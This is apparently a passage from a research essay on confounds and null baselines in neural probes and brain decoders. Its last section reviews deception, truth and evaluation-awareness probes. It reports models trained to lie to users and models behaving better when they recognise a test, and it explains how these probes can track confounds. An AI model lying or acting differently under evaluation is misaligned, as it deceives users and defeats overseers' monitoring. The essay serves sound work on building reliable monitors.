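Chance results are less of a problem with language models because researchers can often collect thousands of prompts. But a permutation test is also less informative for these models. It can show that the activations carry some information about the labels, which is hardly surprising when the labels depend on the model's input text. This doesn't establish whether the model computed the labels or the probe derived them from other information in the activations.

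Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, studied this problem in part-of-speech tagging, where a probe labels each word as a noun, a verb and so on, with 45 tags to choose from. If a probe can tell which word an activation came from, it can memorise the usual tag for each word, and will then be right most of the time even if the model represents no grammar. To measure this ability, Hewitt and Liang gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag and kept it fixed, so that "dog" might have tag 17 in every sentence. No language model could have learned these tags beforehand. They then defined

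selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

On the first layer of ELMo, a 2018 language model, a linear probe scored 97.2% on the real tags and 71.2% on the random ones, for a selectivity of 26.0. A nonlinear probe with 1,000 hidden units scored only 0.1 points higher on the real tags, but it scored 92.8% on the random ones. Its selectivity was 4.5, so we can learn little about ELMo from its high accuracy. Cutting the hidden units to 10 raised selectivity to 16.6 and lowered accuracy by 0.1 points.

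Hewitt and Liang also compared ELMo's layers with an untrained network that received ELMo's word embeddings, the vectors that represent words before any context is taken into account. The linear probe gave these results:

| Activations | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained network | 96.3% | 75.7% | 20.6 |
| ELMo, first layer | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| ELMo, second layer | 96.6% | 65.2% | 31.4 |

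The probe is barely more accurate on the second layer than on a network that has learned nothing from context. Hewitt and Liang take the second layer's higher selectivity as a sign that the probe relies less on word identity there. But nearly all the difference in selectivity comes from the probe's lower accuracy on the random tags. Selectivity can rise because a layer makes words harder to identify, so it doesn't directly measure how much grammar the layer represents. The result is clearer on a task that depends more on context. When a simple probe had to find the word on which each word grammatically depends, it scored 79.9% on the untrained network, 89.7% on the first layer and 84.5% on the second.

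*Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions whether only the probe can account for success on random tags. It obtains the tags by prompting the language model instead of training a separate classifier on the model's activations. This method scored 74.5% on a control task, less than 20 points below its score on the real one. That gap would make it the least selective method in the comparison, but the paper's other tests suggested the opposite. Although the tags are random, each depends on the word it belongs to, and the activations contain the word's identity.

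A control can also test for a different shortcut. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trains probes to predict whether an activation copied from a model's step-by-step reasoning will help it reach the right answer directly. Activations from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could do well by detecting position alone. One control gives all activations at a position the same random label. Another shuffles the real labels among activations at the same position, much as a neuroscientist might shuffle labels within runs. All 50 probes in the main analysis beat this second control, by an average of 0.284 AUROC in one model and 0.263 in the other, so they detected more than position.

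### A hundred untrained copies

Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025), in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, propose comparing a trained network with many copies that have the same architecture but random weights. They apply the same readout to every copy and calculate

*p* = (1 + number of random copies that score at least as high as the trained network) / (*B* + 1)

where *B* is the number of random copies. The added 1 keeps *p* from ever being zero, which no finite number of copies could justify. With 20 copies, the smallest possible value is 1/21, or about 0.048, so the trained network has to beat every one of them to pass the usual 5% threshold. With 100 copies the minimum is about 0.0099.

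They tried the test on three probing tasks, with 100 random copies each time. In the first, linear probes predicted whether each of 1,000 film-review sentences was positive or negative from BERT's activations, averaged over the sentence. The probes did much better than guessing at every layer, but never significantly better than probes on the random copies. A likely reason is that even a random network gives each word its own vector, so the average carries some information about which words the sentence contains, and a probe can learn that "awful" predicts a negative review. Training may still have added something, since the trained network's advantage grew in the later layers, and a larger experiment might find it significant.

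In the second task, part-of-speech tagging, only BERT's middle layers did significantly better than the random copies. Méloux and colleagues point out that the other layers also contain this information. Much of it is already available in the word embeddings and survives a pass through random layers.

The third task, which other researchers had used to look for signs of a "world model" inside language models, was to predict the latitude and longitude of places from their names. This time Méloux and colleagues randomised the layers of Pythia-160m, a small open model, but kept its trained embeddings. A linear probe on the embeddings alone reached an *R*² of about 0.45, meaning that it accounted for about 45% of the variation in the coordinates. Random layers lowered this to about 0.38 by the end of the network. The trained layers did better than the random ones, and the difference was clearly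 significant in the final layers.

Méloux and colleagues conclude that the model eventually represents more spatial information than its embeddings contain. But a layer that merely preserved the embeddings would keep an *R*² of 0.45 and would also beat the random layers. To show that the trained layers add spatial information, researchers would have to compare them directly with the embeddings.

### Interpretable features in random transformers

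Researchers train a probe to detect a property they have chosen. A sparse autoencoder is a network that instead learns a large dictionary of directions, or features, and rebuilds activations using only a few of them at a time. Researchers hope that each feature will match a concept. There may be tens of thousands of features, so researchers often ask a language model to describe each one from the texts that activate it. They then test whether the description helps a model predict where the feature is active. Researchers have taken a high average score as evidence that the features are meaningful.

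In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025), Heap, Lawson and colleagues ran this procedure on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They compared each trained model with several random versions, some of which kept the trained embeddings. The scores for the trained and random versions overlapped in the largest model but differed more in smaller ones. They also fed a trained model fresh noise in place of each embedding, so that a word no longer had the same vector each time it appeared. The scores fell almost to chance, which suggests that they depend heavily on words having consistent vectors.

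The mathematics helps explain why a random network can have interpretable features. Suppose that an activation *x* is the sum of a few active features:

*x* = *Dz*

Here *z* lists how active each feature is, with zeros for most of them, and the columns of *D* are the features' directions. Multiplying by a random weight matrix *W* gives

*Wx* = (*WD*)*z*

The directions have changed, but *z* is the same, so an autoencoder can still look for the original features. Language is plausibly sparse in this way, since any passage uses few of the possible words and ideas. Real layers are also nonlinear, and in small simulations Heap and colleagues found signs that random layers may make their inputs sparser. They do not determine how much each effect contributes.

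The features did differ in a way the scores didn't capture. In the random models, most features were active on only one or a few distinct tokens, whereas in the trained models, features in later layers were active on a wider range of tokens. Heap and colleagues claim only that a high average score can't show that autoencoders find more in trained models, not that they find nothing more.

Later work has found measures that better separate trained models from random ones. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) again obtained high description scores from a random GPT-2, but its features didn't recur when the autoencoder was retrained from a different random seed. *The Signs Were Always There* (2026) looks for features in the raw dimensions of the activations, without an autoencoder. Trained models scored between 0.76 and 0.84, and their random counterparts between 0.60 and 0.68.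 The paper used only one random copy per model, so *p* could not fall below 0.5 by Méloux and colleagues' formula, but chance is unlikely to explain such a large gap in all three models.

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) kept the language model trained but fixed part of the autoencoder at random values, or let its directions move only a limited distance from a random start. These restricted autoencoders scored 0.87 for interpretability, compared with 0.90 for ordinary ones. On a test of editing the model's behaviour, they scored 0.73, compared with 0.72. However, the limit on movement still let a direction turn by about 37 degrees, which leaves a lot of room for learning in a space with thousands of dimensions.

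Korznikov and colleagues' second experiment is harder to dismiss. They built artificial activations from 3,200 known features, some much more common than others. Three of four autoencoder designs accounted for about 71% of the variation in the activations but recovered only 7% to 9% of the features. The fourth recovered 43%.

### Choosing a null

These nulls preserve different things, so beating one supports a different conclusion from beating another.

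| Null | What it preserves | What beating it supports |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffled labels | The recorded activity and the analysis | The activity carries information about the labels |
| Control task | The link between each word and one label | The probe does more than memorise a label for each word |
| Random weights throughout | The text and the architecture | Training contributed to the score |
| Random layers, trained embeddings | The text, the architecture and the word vectors | The layers' training contributed to the score |
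| Random parts in the autoencoder | The trained language model | The autoencoder's own learning contributed to the score |

A null also has to suit the readout. Méloux and colleagues suggest random rotations of the activations as one option that takes little compute. But an ordinary linear probe can learn rotated weights and score as well as before, so this null can't test it. Rotation is more useful for testing claims about individual neurons, because it mixes their activations together.

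The main objection to using random networks as nulls is that they aren't much like a dead salmon. The salmon's brain carried no information about the photographs, and the apparent activity disappeared with a proper correction. A random transformer receives the text, and much of the text remains in its activations. A probe that succeeds there is using real information, which no correction for multiple tests would or should remove. Probing a random transformer is more like running a decoder on the photographs themselves.

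This objection changes what the null can show, but it doesn't make the null useless. If a trained and a random network score equally well, the property may still be present in both, and the trained network may even use it, though that is a separate question. But the researcher can't cite the score as evidence of something the network learned. Méloux and colleagues therefore focus on how much better the trained network scores than the random one. A probe with no such improvement might still work as a detector, but a classifier that reads the text directly would probably work too. Researchers should try one before they attribute the result to the model's internal states.

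## How have brain decoders succeeded by reading the wrong signal?

A decoder that beats its baseline has found information about the labels, but that information may come from a confound, such as a difference in head movement, rather than from what the researcher set out to study. Confounds also affect older methods of analysing brain scans, but decoders are more vulnerable to them.

### Differences that don't cancel out

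In *Confounds in multivariate pattern analysis*, Todd, Nystrom and Cohen (2013) traced the problem to how researchers combine results from different people. A traditional analysis calculates the difference in activity between two conditions for each person, then tests whether the average difference is zero. A decoding study usually calculates an accuracy for each person, then tests whether the average accuracy is above chance. Accuracy doesn't show which condition had more activity, so opposite differences in two people can't cancel out.

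Discover's *fMRI* gives the example of people who imagine apples and bananas. Some find apples easier to imagine, perhaps because they ate one for breakfast, and others find bananas easier. A brain region that responds to effort will be more active for bananas in the first group and for apples in the second. A decoder trained separately on each person will succeed with all of them, even if the region contains no information about fruit.

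Let *d* be the difference in the region's average response between the two tasks, divided by the standard deviation from trial to trial. If the noise follows a normal distribution, the best possible decoder has

accuracy = Φ(|*d*| / 2)

where Φ gives the probability that a standard normal variable falls below a value. Suppose *d* is +0.5 in ten people and −0.5 in ten others. The average difference is zero, so a traditional analysis finds nothing. But Φ(0.25) is about 0.60, so the decoder can reach 60% in all 20 people.

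Researchers often have half the participants start with one task and half with the other, so that tiredness affects both tasks equally on average across the group. But each person still does one task while more tired, and a decoder can use that difference to tell the tasks apart.

Todd and colleagues tested their argument on rules that link stimuli to responses, which several studies had reported decoding from the prefrontal cortex. In their own fMRI data, they also seemed to decode the rules there, but they found nothing with a traditional analysis. Neither rule took participants longer on average, but individuals differed in which rule was slower for them. When the researchers controlled for reaction time, the decoding result disappeared.

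In *Coping with confounds in multivoxel pattern analysis* (Woolgar, Golland and Bode, 2014), the same correction made almost no difference to rule decoding. Reaction time therefore explains some results and not others, so researchers have to check for it in each study. *Decomposing Cognitive Processes in the mPFC during Self-Thinking* (2025) checked a region where a decoder distinguished thinking about oneself from thinking about another person with 63.1% accuracy. Participants were slower when they thought about themselves, but speed is an unlikely explanation, because a decoder trained to distinguish slow blocks from fast ones reached only 51.7%, which was not significantly above chance.

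Todd and colleagues accepted using a brain region to predict behaviour but objected to the further claim that the region represents a particular kind of information.

### A clock in the EEG

In 2017 Spampinato and colleagues reported 82.9% accuracy in identifying from EEG which of 40 object categories a person was looking at. Chance was 2.5%, and the best earlier result they cited was 29% for far fewer categories. Six people viewed 50 photographs from each category. All 50 appeared in one 25-second block, followed by a blank screen for 10 seconds before the next category.

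The test photographs came from the same blocks as the training photographs. EEG voltages drift slowly, partly because of changes in the skin, so recordings made close together resemble one another whatever the person sees. A classifier could therefore learn what the signal looked like during the 25-second block of pizza photographs and recognise that period instead of the brain's response to the photographs.

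In *The Perils and Pitfalls of Block Design for EEG Classification Experiments*, Li, Johansen and colleagues (2021) repeated the experiment with six new people, using both the original blocks and a random order. With the random order, accuracy fell to chance. They then gave all 50 pictures in each random block the same arbitrary label, although the pictures showed different things, and accuracy without filtering rose to nearly 100%.

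The original recordings also showed signs of drift. Classifiers did well with a single instant of EEG, chosen at random while a picture was on the screen, so they probably did not rely on how the brain's response to the picture unfolded over time. Their accuracy fell to chance on a person whose data was not used in training. The original paper described a filter that would have removed slow drift, but the original team told Li and colleagues that the description was a misprint. When Li and colleagues applied such a filter, the original classifier's accuracy dropped from about 93% to about 32%.

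*Confounds in the Data* (Ahmed, Wilbur and colleagues, 2022), a follow-up from the same laboratory, reports results for each of the six new people. The table gives the lowest and highest accuracy of one classifier, a small convolutional network.

| Test | Without filtering | With filtering |
|---|---|---|
| Blocks of one category | 72.3–99.5% | 37.8–70.5% |
| Random order, true categories | 2.2–3.6% | 2.1–2.9% |
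| Random order, one arbitrary label per block | 94.5–100% | 19.2–84.1% |
| Trained on one recording, tested on another with the same order | 3.8–13.4% | 2.3–5.3% |

According to the paper's text, filtering the block recordings brings every classifier down to chance, but the first row contradicts this. Filtering weakens the drift but often leaves enough to identify the block. The last row covers five people who saw the same sequence twice. Another classifier reached 42% on one of them without filtering, presumably because the signal drifts similarly after the start of each recording. Holding out a whole recording is therefore not enough if the order stays the same. When the order differed, accuracy was close to chance.

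The original team replied in *Correct block-design experiments mitigate temporal correlation bias in EEG classification* (Palazzo, Spampinato and colleagues, 2020) and accepted that drift had inflated the 83%. But their newer classifier still reached 48.8% on the block recordings when they kept only frequencies between 55 and 95 Hz, which they considered too fast to reflect slow drift. They also tested classifiers on EEG recorded during the blank screens between blocks. A classifier that relied on drift should assign a blank to the category just before or after it. The classifiers did so between 3.8% and 9.1% of the time, compared with 5% by chance.

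Palazzo and colleagues blamed Li's results on sessions that ran for more than 23 minutes without a reported break, compared with about four minutes in the original study. Bored participants might have stopped attending to the pictures, which would leave little in the EEG except drift. When they applied Li's filter and type of classifier to their own random-order recordings, Palazzo and colleagues decoded arbitrary block labels with 19.6% accuracy, whereas Li's team had obtained 53%.

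The amount of drift varies between experiments, but that doesn't make the 48.8% result reliable. Fast activity can also change slowly in strength, for instance as scalp muscles tense, and removing low frequencies wouldn't stop a classifier from using that change. The blank-screen test is better evidence, though a classifier trained on responses to pictures might not recognise the same drift when the screen is blank. Most importantly, Palazzo and colleagues ran their own random-order session, which lasted only about 11.5 minutes, and their classifiers still performed at chance on the true categories. They argue that the random order itself suppresses the brain's response.

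To test whether more data would help, Ahmed, Wilbur and colleagues (2021), in *Object classification from randomized EEG trials*, showed one person 40,000 pictures in random order over ten sessions. Each picture stayed up for two seconds, followed by a one-second pause, and the averaged EEG confirmed that the person was responding to the pictures. The best of eight classifiers reached 7.0% accuracy, and Palazzo's newer one scored 2.5%, exactly chance. The runs still lasted 20 minutes, so lapses of attention may have lowered the scores. EEG evidently contains some information about object categories, but this result gives no reason to expect accuracy near 50%.

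In *Still an Ineffective Method With supertrials/ERPs*, Bharadwaj, Wilbur and Siskind (2023) again found the newer classifier ineffective, this time on averaged trials. Palazzo, Spampinato and colleagues (2024) replied in *Rebuttal to 'Comments on 'Decoding Brain Representations by Multimodal Learning''* that this evaluation was ineffective and unfair.

Xu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Beware of Overestimated Decoding Performance Arising from Temporal Autocorrelations in Electroencephalogram Signals*, put EEG caps on ten watermelons. They recorded each for more than an hour, divided the recordings according to the 2017 timetable, and assigned each block one of the 40 categories. A simple network identified the category with 88.8% accuracy, and with 69.8% accuracy on recordings of people who had been listening to speech and had seen none of the pictures. Xu and colleagues also imitated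 two other common designs, one for decoding emotions and one for decoding attention to sounds. In these, accuracy fell to chance when no block contributed to both training and testing. The watermelon results show that the 2017 design can produce a high score without any brain activity, though they don't measure how much drift remained in Palazzo's filtered data.

Researchers still use such designs. *CrossPT-EEG* (2024), an image dataset, groups pictures by category to make the task less demanding, and reports higher accuracy on the first few test pictures, which were shown closest in time to the training pictures. Ravishankar, Ghosh and colleagues (2026), in *Handwriting decoding as a challenging motor task for EEG Foundation Models*, found similar problems in studies that decode handwriting. When people wrote each letter in its own block, the decoder mostly confused letters written close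 together in time rather than letters with similar shapes.

An earlier handwriting study had reported 94% accuracy on ten characters, but participants wrote each character in its own box on a tablet. Ravishankar and colleagues reached 85.6% using only one component of the EEG, which reflected horizontal eye movement. In their own experiment, people wrote four letters in a shuffled order while looking at a fixed point. The best decoder averaged 41.3%, where chance was 25%.

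### Sound in the electrodes

Intracranial electrodes can pick up a participant's voice. Speech decoders often rely on high-gamma activity, at roughly 70 to 150 Hz, and the pitch of the human voice overlaps with this range. In 2020 Roussel and colleagues warned that sound could contaminate such recordings. According to *High‐density intracranial recordings reveal a distinct site in anterior dorsal precentral cortex*, the suspected cause is that vibration produces electrical noise in certain wiring setups. A decoder might then reconstruct speech from the recorded voice instead of brain activity, and it would fail for a patient who can't speak.

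*High-resolution neural recordings improve the accuracy of speech decoding* (2023) describes a test for whether sound from the speaker's voice has leaked into the electrode recordings. The researchers split the microphone and electrode signals into frequency bands, then correlate every audio band with every electrode band to make a grid for each electrode. Leaked sound keeps its frequency, so a 100 Hz component of the voice appears at 100 Hz in the electrode signal, and the correlations along the grid's diagonal should be unusually high. Neural activity may also rise and fall with speech, but it has less reason to match the sound frequency by frequency. The researchers average the diagonal between 70 and 150 Hz and compare it with the same average in 10,000 shuffled versions of the grid.

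Researchers who have run such checks have found contamination in some cases but not others. *Online speech synthesis using a chronically implanted brain–computer interface* (2024) reports one channel that was probably contaminated on three recording days. The team replaced that channel's signal with the average of neighbouring channels. In the study of speech perception that described the wiring problem, the correlations between brain activity and sound varied greatly during a film and lay below 115 Hz, where the contamination Roussel found began, and the researchers concluded that their results were valid.

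*Representation of internal speech by single neurons in human supramarginal gyrus* (2024) offers stronger evidence that its decoder read neural activity rather than leaked sound. The decoder identified words that participants said only in their heads, while the microphone detected nothing. Electrodes in another brain area carried no decodable information about the words even when a participant spoke aloud, although leaked sound would probably have reached those electrodes too.

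This evidence doesn't show how many older speech decoders benefited from leaked sound. The grid test can detect contamination in a channel, but it can't measure how much a decoder used it. *A supervised data-driven spatial filter denoising method for speech artifacts* found that trying to clean the recordings with traditional re-referencing, which subtracts a reference signal from each channel, could degrade them. A filter designed to find and remove the sound preserved the neural activity better.

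### Columns, maps or edges

Sometimes a decoder reads the intended feature, but researchers are wrong about how the brain signal carries it. Kamitani and Tong proposed that they could decode the orientation of stripes because each voxel contained a slightly uneven mix of tiny columns of cells. *Natural scene sampling reveals reliable coarse-scale orientation tuning in human V1* (2022) notes that these columns are about 0.7 to 0.8 mm wide in people, so if the explanation is right, decoding can reveal structures much smaller than a voxel.

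A coarser pattern could produce the same result. In the primary visual cortex (V1), voxels tend to respond more strongly to lines that point towards the centre of gaze. Horizontal stripes therefore produce stronger responses in voxels that represent the left and right of the scene, while vertical stripes do so in voxels that represent the top and bottom. A decoder can use this large map to identify orientation without any signal from the columns, and Freeman and colleagues argued in 2011 that orientation decoding depends on the map.

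*Stimulus vignetting and orientation selectivity in human visual cortex* (Roth, Heeger and Merriam, 2018) then questioned whether the map itself reflected a preference for orientation. The edge of a patch of stripes affects the response differently depending on the angle at which the stripes meet it. Neighbouring points on the retina correspond to neighbouring points in V1, so effects at different parts of the edge show up in different voxels (de Lange and Ekman, 2018, *Framing orientation selectivity*). Turning the stripes moves these effects around the patch, and a decoder can detect the change. Roth and colleagues predicted the effect with a model of V1, confirmed it in fMRI experiments, and concluded that the edge can wholly determine the orientation preferences measured at this scale.

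The 2022 study found a reliable coarse map using natural scenes, which don't consist of one set of stripes inside a frame. So the map is probably not just a product of the frame's edges, although those edges may still have contributed to the earlier decoding results. The columns may also contribute, but successful decoding is no longer good evidence that they do.

This dispute weakens Kamitani and Tong's explanation more than it weakens their attention experiment. People saw the same overlapping gratings, with the same edges, whichever grating they attended to, so the stimulus alone can't explain the decoder's success. But attention might strengthen the response to a grating's edges as well as to the rest of it, so the experiment doesn't show which signal the decoder used.

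### Removing a confound afterwards

Snoek, Miletić and Scholte (2018), in *How to control for confounds in decoding analyses of neuroimaging data*, describe uncertainty about where a decoder gets its information as a fundamental limitation of the method. The best remedy is an experiment in which the confound doesn't vary with the target. If the data already exist, researchers can run the same decoder on the confound alone to see how much the confound might contribute, but removing its influence is harder.

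In a traditional analysis, researchers can add the confound to the statistical model as another variable. *Confounds in neuroimaging* points out that adding it to a decoder's inputs would be counterproductive, because the decoder would use it to make predictions. Researchers therefore use balancing or regression instead.

Balancing means discarding data until the confound no longer differs between the groups. For example, to predict sex from brain scans without relying on physical strength, a researcher could match each man with an equally strong woman. This would discard many of the strongest and weakest people, leaving a smaller sample with a narrower range of strength.

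The trials that remain after balancing may also be unusually easy to decode. Suppose people respond more slowly under rule A, and a researcher drops the slowest A trials to match response times across the two rules. If attention had lapsed on those trials, their brain patterns were probably weak, and accuracy on the rest will overstate how well the decoder works in general. *Effector-dependent neural representations of perceptual decisions independent of motor actions* (2025) repeated its balanced analysis on 100 random subsets of trials. This makes the result depend less on any one subset, but it can't correct a bias that all the subsets share.

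Regression keeps all the data and subtracts the part of each voxel's signal that the confound predicts:

corrected signal = *x* − *Cβ*

Here *x* is the signal, *C* contains the confound values, and *β* contains their estimated effects on the signal. Estimating *β* from the whole dataset before cross-validation can push accuracy below chance. In an extreme case, the confound coincides exactly with the labels "face" and "house", so the correction makes the average signal zero in both groups. Suppose there are 20 face trials, and the four held out for testing happen to average +1. The other 16 must then average −0.25. If the house trials average zero in both the training and test sets, the decoder learns that faces have the lower signal and tends to misclassify the four held-out faces. The effect is weaker when the confound only partly coincides with the labels.

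The solution is to estimate *β* from the training trials alone in each fold, then use that estimate to correct both the training and test trials, so the held-out faces don't influence the training data. *Distributed activity in the human posterior putamen distinguishes goal-directed from habitual control* follows this procedure.

Even then, regression can remove only the confounds that researchers measured, and a linear correction will miss nonlinear effects. It can also remove signal. If one rule is harder to represent and therefore takes longer to apply, subtracting the effect of reaction time will also subtract some of the representation. In the 2017 EEG recordings, each category had its own stretch of time, so a correction that fully removed the effect of time would also remove every difference between the categories.

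## Do probes for deception, truth and test awareness read what they are named for?

Probes can rely on confounds too. This matters most for probes meant to reveal whether a language model is deceiving someone, whether it represents a statement as true, or whether it recognises that someone is testing it. AI companies could use such probes to monitor models whose answers they can't simply trust. A probe that detects something else could falsely reassure them or raise many false alarms.

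### Building a deception probe

In 2025 Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues published linear probes for strategic deception, in which a model tries to create a false belief to achieve something. Many later studies build on these probes or try to break them. Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) explain how to train one in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*. The researcher first gives the model one of two instructions, "Pretend you are an honest person making statements about the world" or the same sentence with "a deceptive person". The researcher then inserts the same fact after either instruction, for example one about blue whales, as if the model had written it. The training data leave out the last five tokens, so the text stops before it is clear whether the statement is true. For each remaining token, the researcher records the activations at a chosen layer and trains a linear probe to predict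 from them which instruction the model received. To judge a new response, the researcher averages the probe's scores across its tokens and flags the response if the average exceeds a threshold.

The probes seemed to work well on deception such as concealing insider trading, which was far more elaborate than what they had trained on. Jayabahu (2026), in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, gives their AUROC as 0.96 to 0.999. Goldowsky-Dill's team also reported catching at least 96% of deceptive responses with a threshold meant to flag only 1% of ordinary ones. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, could reproduce this result only by copying an apparent mistake in the released code, which set the threshold from the scores of individual tokens instead of the average for each response. Correcting the threshold lowered the share caught on a role-play test from 96% to 73.2%. The mistake doesn't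 affect the AUROC figures, because AUROC doesn't depend on a threshold.

A more basic problem lies in the training label, which records the instruction and not whether the model lied. Suppose the model writes its own answers, half of them under each instruction. Jayabahu shows that the label then matches "the model lied" in this share of cases:

agreement = ½ [(1 − *d*(honest)) + *d*(deceptive)]

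where *d* is how often the model lies under each instruction. If it lies 5% of the time when told to be honest and 85% of the time when told to deceive, the agreement is 90%. In the original training data the model doesn't write the answers at all. The text is the same in both conditions, so the probe can use anything that the instruction changes in the activations. That might be an intention to deceive, but it might also be the role the model is playing, or a trace of the word "deceptive". In one of Jayabahu's controls, the inserted answers didn't address the question, so none of them could be a lie, and probes could still tell which instruction the model had received.

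Natarajan and colleagues trained 2,000 probes with different instructions, facts, layers and choices of token, and found that the instructions accounted for 70.6% of the variation in AUROC and the facts for only 2.5%. They conclude that the probes detect the intent to deceive rather than the content of a statement. But probes that detected only the role or the wording of the instructions would produce much the same pattern.

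### The search for a truth direction

Researchers had met this problem before, when they looked for truth instead of deception. Burns and colleagues (2022) tried to do without labels. They turned each question into two statements, one with the answer "yes" and one with "no", and searched for a probe that minimised

[*p*(yes) − (1 − *p*(no))]² + min(*p*(yes), *p*(no))²

The first term requires the two probabilities to sum to one, as they should if exactly one statement is true. The second discourages the probe from giving both 50%. Truth meets these conditions, but so does any other property that exactly one statement in each pair has. Farquhar and colleagues proved this in 2023. When they added one of two irrelevant words to each question at random, unsupervised methods often sorted the questions by that word.

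Labels don't solve the problem by themselves. Levinstein and Herrmann showed in 2023 that probes trained on labelled true and false statements could fail when someone inserted the word "not". A model of the activations that Bürger and colleagues proposed in 2024 helps explain why:

*a* = *μ* + *τ* *t*_G + *τp* *t*_P

Here *τ* is +1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, while *p* is +1 for an ordinary statement and −1 for a negated one. The direction *t*_G tracks truth in both kinds of statement, and *t*_P reverses under negation. The simplest linear probe, which *Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026) calls a mass-mean probe, just subtracts the average activation of one class from that of the other. Trained only on ordinary statements, it finds the direction *t*_G + *t*_P. On negated statements, the gap between true and false along this direction is proportional to

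(*t*_G + *t*_P) · (*t*_G − *t*_P) = |*t*_G|² − |*t*_P|²

If *t*_P is the longer vector, the gap is negative and the probe calls true statements false.

Within a single model, whether a truth probe works on negated statements can depend on the layer it is trained on. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026), probes trained on ordinary statements were nearly perfect on such statements from layer 4 onwards. On negated statements, the probes from layers 4 to 10 had an AUROC near zero, which means they almost always ranked false statements as more likely to be true than true ones. Probes from the middle layers did well on both kinds of statement.

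Training on both kinds of statement separates the two directions. *Social Priors* (2026) trained a probe this way on statements about cities and translations. It reached an AUROC between 0.94 and 1.00 on held-out statements in each of 15 models, and it passed a negation check on claims the models had learned from fictional worlds. But at a threshold allowing 1% false positives, the median detection rate was only 50%.

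### Tests that look like tests

A model that recognises a safety test might behave better during the test than it would in ordinary use. Researchers have trained probes to distinguish test prompts from those written by real users. *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) reports an AUROC of 0.816 for one such probe. Random probes scored 0.517, a classifier that used only the prompt's length scored 0.584, and one that counted special characters scored 0.598. Length or punctuation alone is therefore unlikely to explain the probe's score, but test questions differ from chat messages in many other ways.

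One of them is layout, since benchmarks tend to use fixed templates, such as a question followed by four lettered options. Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, varied layout and purpose independently, which gave four groups of prompts. To get ordinary messages that looked like benchmark questions, Devbunova had another language model rewrite chat messages in that format. The test prompts that looked like chat were the opening lines of conversations in a dialogue benchmark. Devbunova trained one probe on Llama 3.1 8B in the usual way, using benchmark questions and chat messages of similar length, and another on all four groups. The table gives the percentage of prompts that each probe classified as a test.

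| Prompts | Layout | Intended label | Usual training | Training on all four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark questions | Benchmark | Test | 98.8% | 98.5% |
| Chat messages | Free-form | Ordinary use | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Rewritten chat messages | Benchmark | Ordinary use | 94.5% | 7.2% |
| Opening lines of dialogues | Free-form | Test | 0.0% | 100.0% |

The usual probe's output tracked the layout almost perfectly. Rewriting chat messages in a formal academic style without the template had almost no effect on that output, so the probe wasn't responding to tone.

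The success of the other probe is harder to interpret. All its "ordinary use" prompts began as messages from one chat collection, while its "test" prompts came from other datasets, and it was scored on prompts from the same four groups, so it could have learned to recognise the datasets. Its score of 100% on the dialogues is suspicious, because little in the first line of a conversation suggests a test. The "ordinary use" label is also debatable for chat messages rewritten as multiple-choice questions. A person would probably take such a question for a test, and the model might represent it as one too.

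The usual training contrast closely resembles the EEG experiment in which every category of picture had its own block of time. In both, the confound coincided with the label, and accuracy collapsed when researchers separated the two. But a model may use layout to recognise a test, whereas slow drift in an EEG is unrelated to recognising a picture. Donnelly and colleagues trained a model to add a section sign when it treated a prompt as a test. The model added the sign for 99.7% of the questions in MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark, but for only 2.6% of the harmful requests in StrongREJECT, which is also a benchmark. Removing every effect of layout could therefore remove part of the model's recognition of tests, much as correcting for reaction time can remove part of a brain's response to a difficult rule.

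Donnelly and colleagues also found a cruder cue. Every prompt in the BBH benchmark began with either "Answer" or "Make", and that word alone predicted the section sign with an AUROC of 0.973. One probe, built from contrasting descriptions of testing and deployment, scored 0.931 on BBH but between 0.44 and 0.50 on the other three sets of prompts, so a researcher who used only BBH would have thought it excellent. The best of the ten probes had a median score of 0.661 across the four sets.

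Matching the training prompts more carefully helps. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) builds its probe from 16 pairs of prompts, one framed as a test and the other as a request for help. The prompts in each pair share a task, style and length, which removes the difference in layout. But some of the test prompts explicitly mention a benchmark, so the probe might respond to any mention of testing, including a user's question about how benchmarks work.

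### When truth and the prescribed answer coincide

In the format study, some prompts could in principle have separated layout from purpose, but Jayabahu examined a case in which the training data cannot separate two explanations. The system prompt states a secret bit, 0 or 1, and a user who claims to be an ally or a rival asks for it. The model should tell an ally the true bit and a rival the opposite one.

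| User | True bit | Prescribed answer |
|---|---|---|
| Ally | 0 | 0 |
| Ally | 1 | 1 |
| Rival | 0 | 1 |
| Rival | 1 | 0 |

It seems sensible to train a truth probe where the model has no reason to lie, which here means on allies. But for allies the last two columns are identical, so training a probe for the truth and training one for the prescribed answer produce exactly the same weights. Jayabahu calls this perfect aliasing. For rivals the columns are opposites, so the probe's two scores must satisfy

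AUROC for the prescribed answer = 1 − AUROC for the truth

Jayabahu used rewards to train Gemma 2 9B until it lied to every rival. At the final layer, a truth probe trained on allies had an AUROC of 0.006 when tested on rivals. A probe trained on allies and rivals together scored 1.000 on the same activations, so the first probe's low score does not show that the model had learned to hide the truth or had stopped representing it.

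This second probe had about twice as many training examples, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the improvement came from separating the labels. The probe might also have read a copy of the bit left over from the system prompt. To check this, Jayabahu made a version in which the model had to work out the bit by comparing two quantities. A probe could read the bit by layer 4 when the prompt stated it, but in this version the probe's score stayed at chance through layer 16 before rising to 1.000. The late rise suggests that the probe read something the model had computed. But none of the models lied reliably in this version, so it doesn't reproduce the original result.

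Perfect aliasing doesn't determine which of the aliased variables a probe will track. Two other models gave rivals the same answer whatever the bit was, and their probes, trained on allies, scored 0.815 and 0.969 for the truth. Accuracy on held-out ally trials doesn't show which variable a probe tracks either. With one wording of the instructions to Llama 3.1 8B, two probes classified every held-out ally trial correctly. When both were tested on the same rival trials, the one trained with that wording scored 0.080 and the one trained with a different wording scored 0.986.

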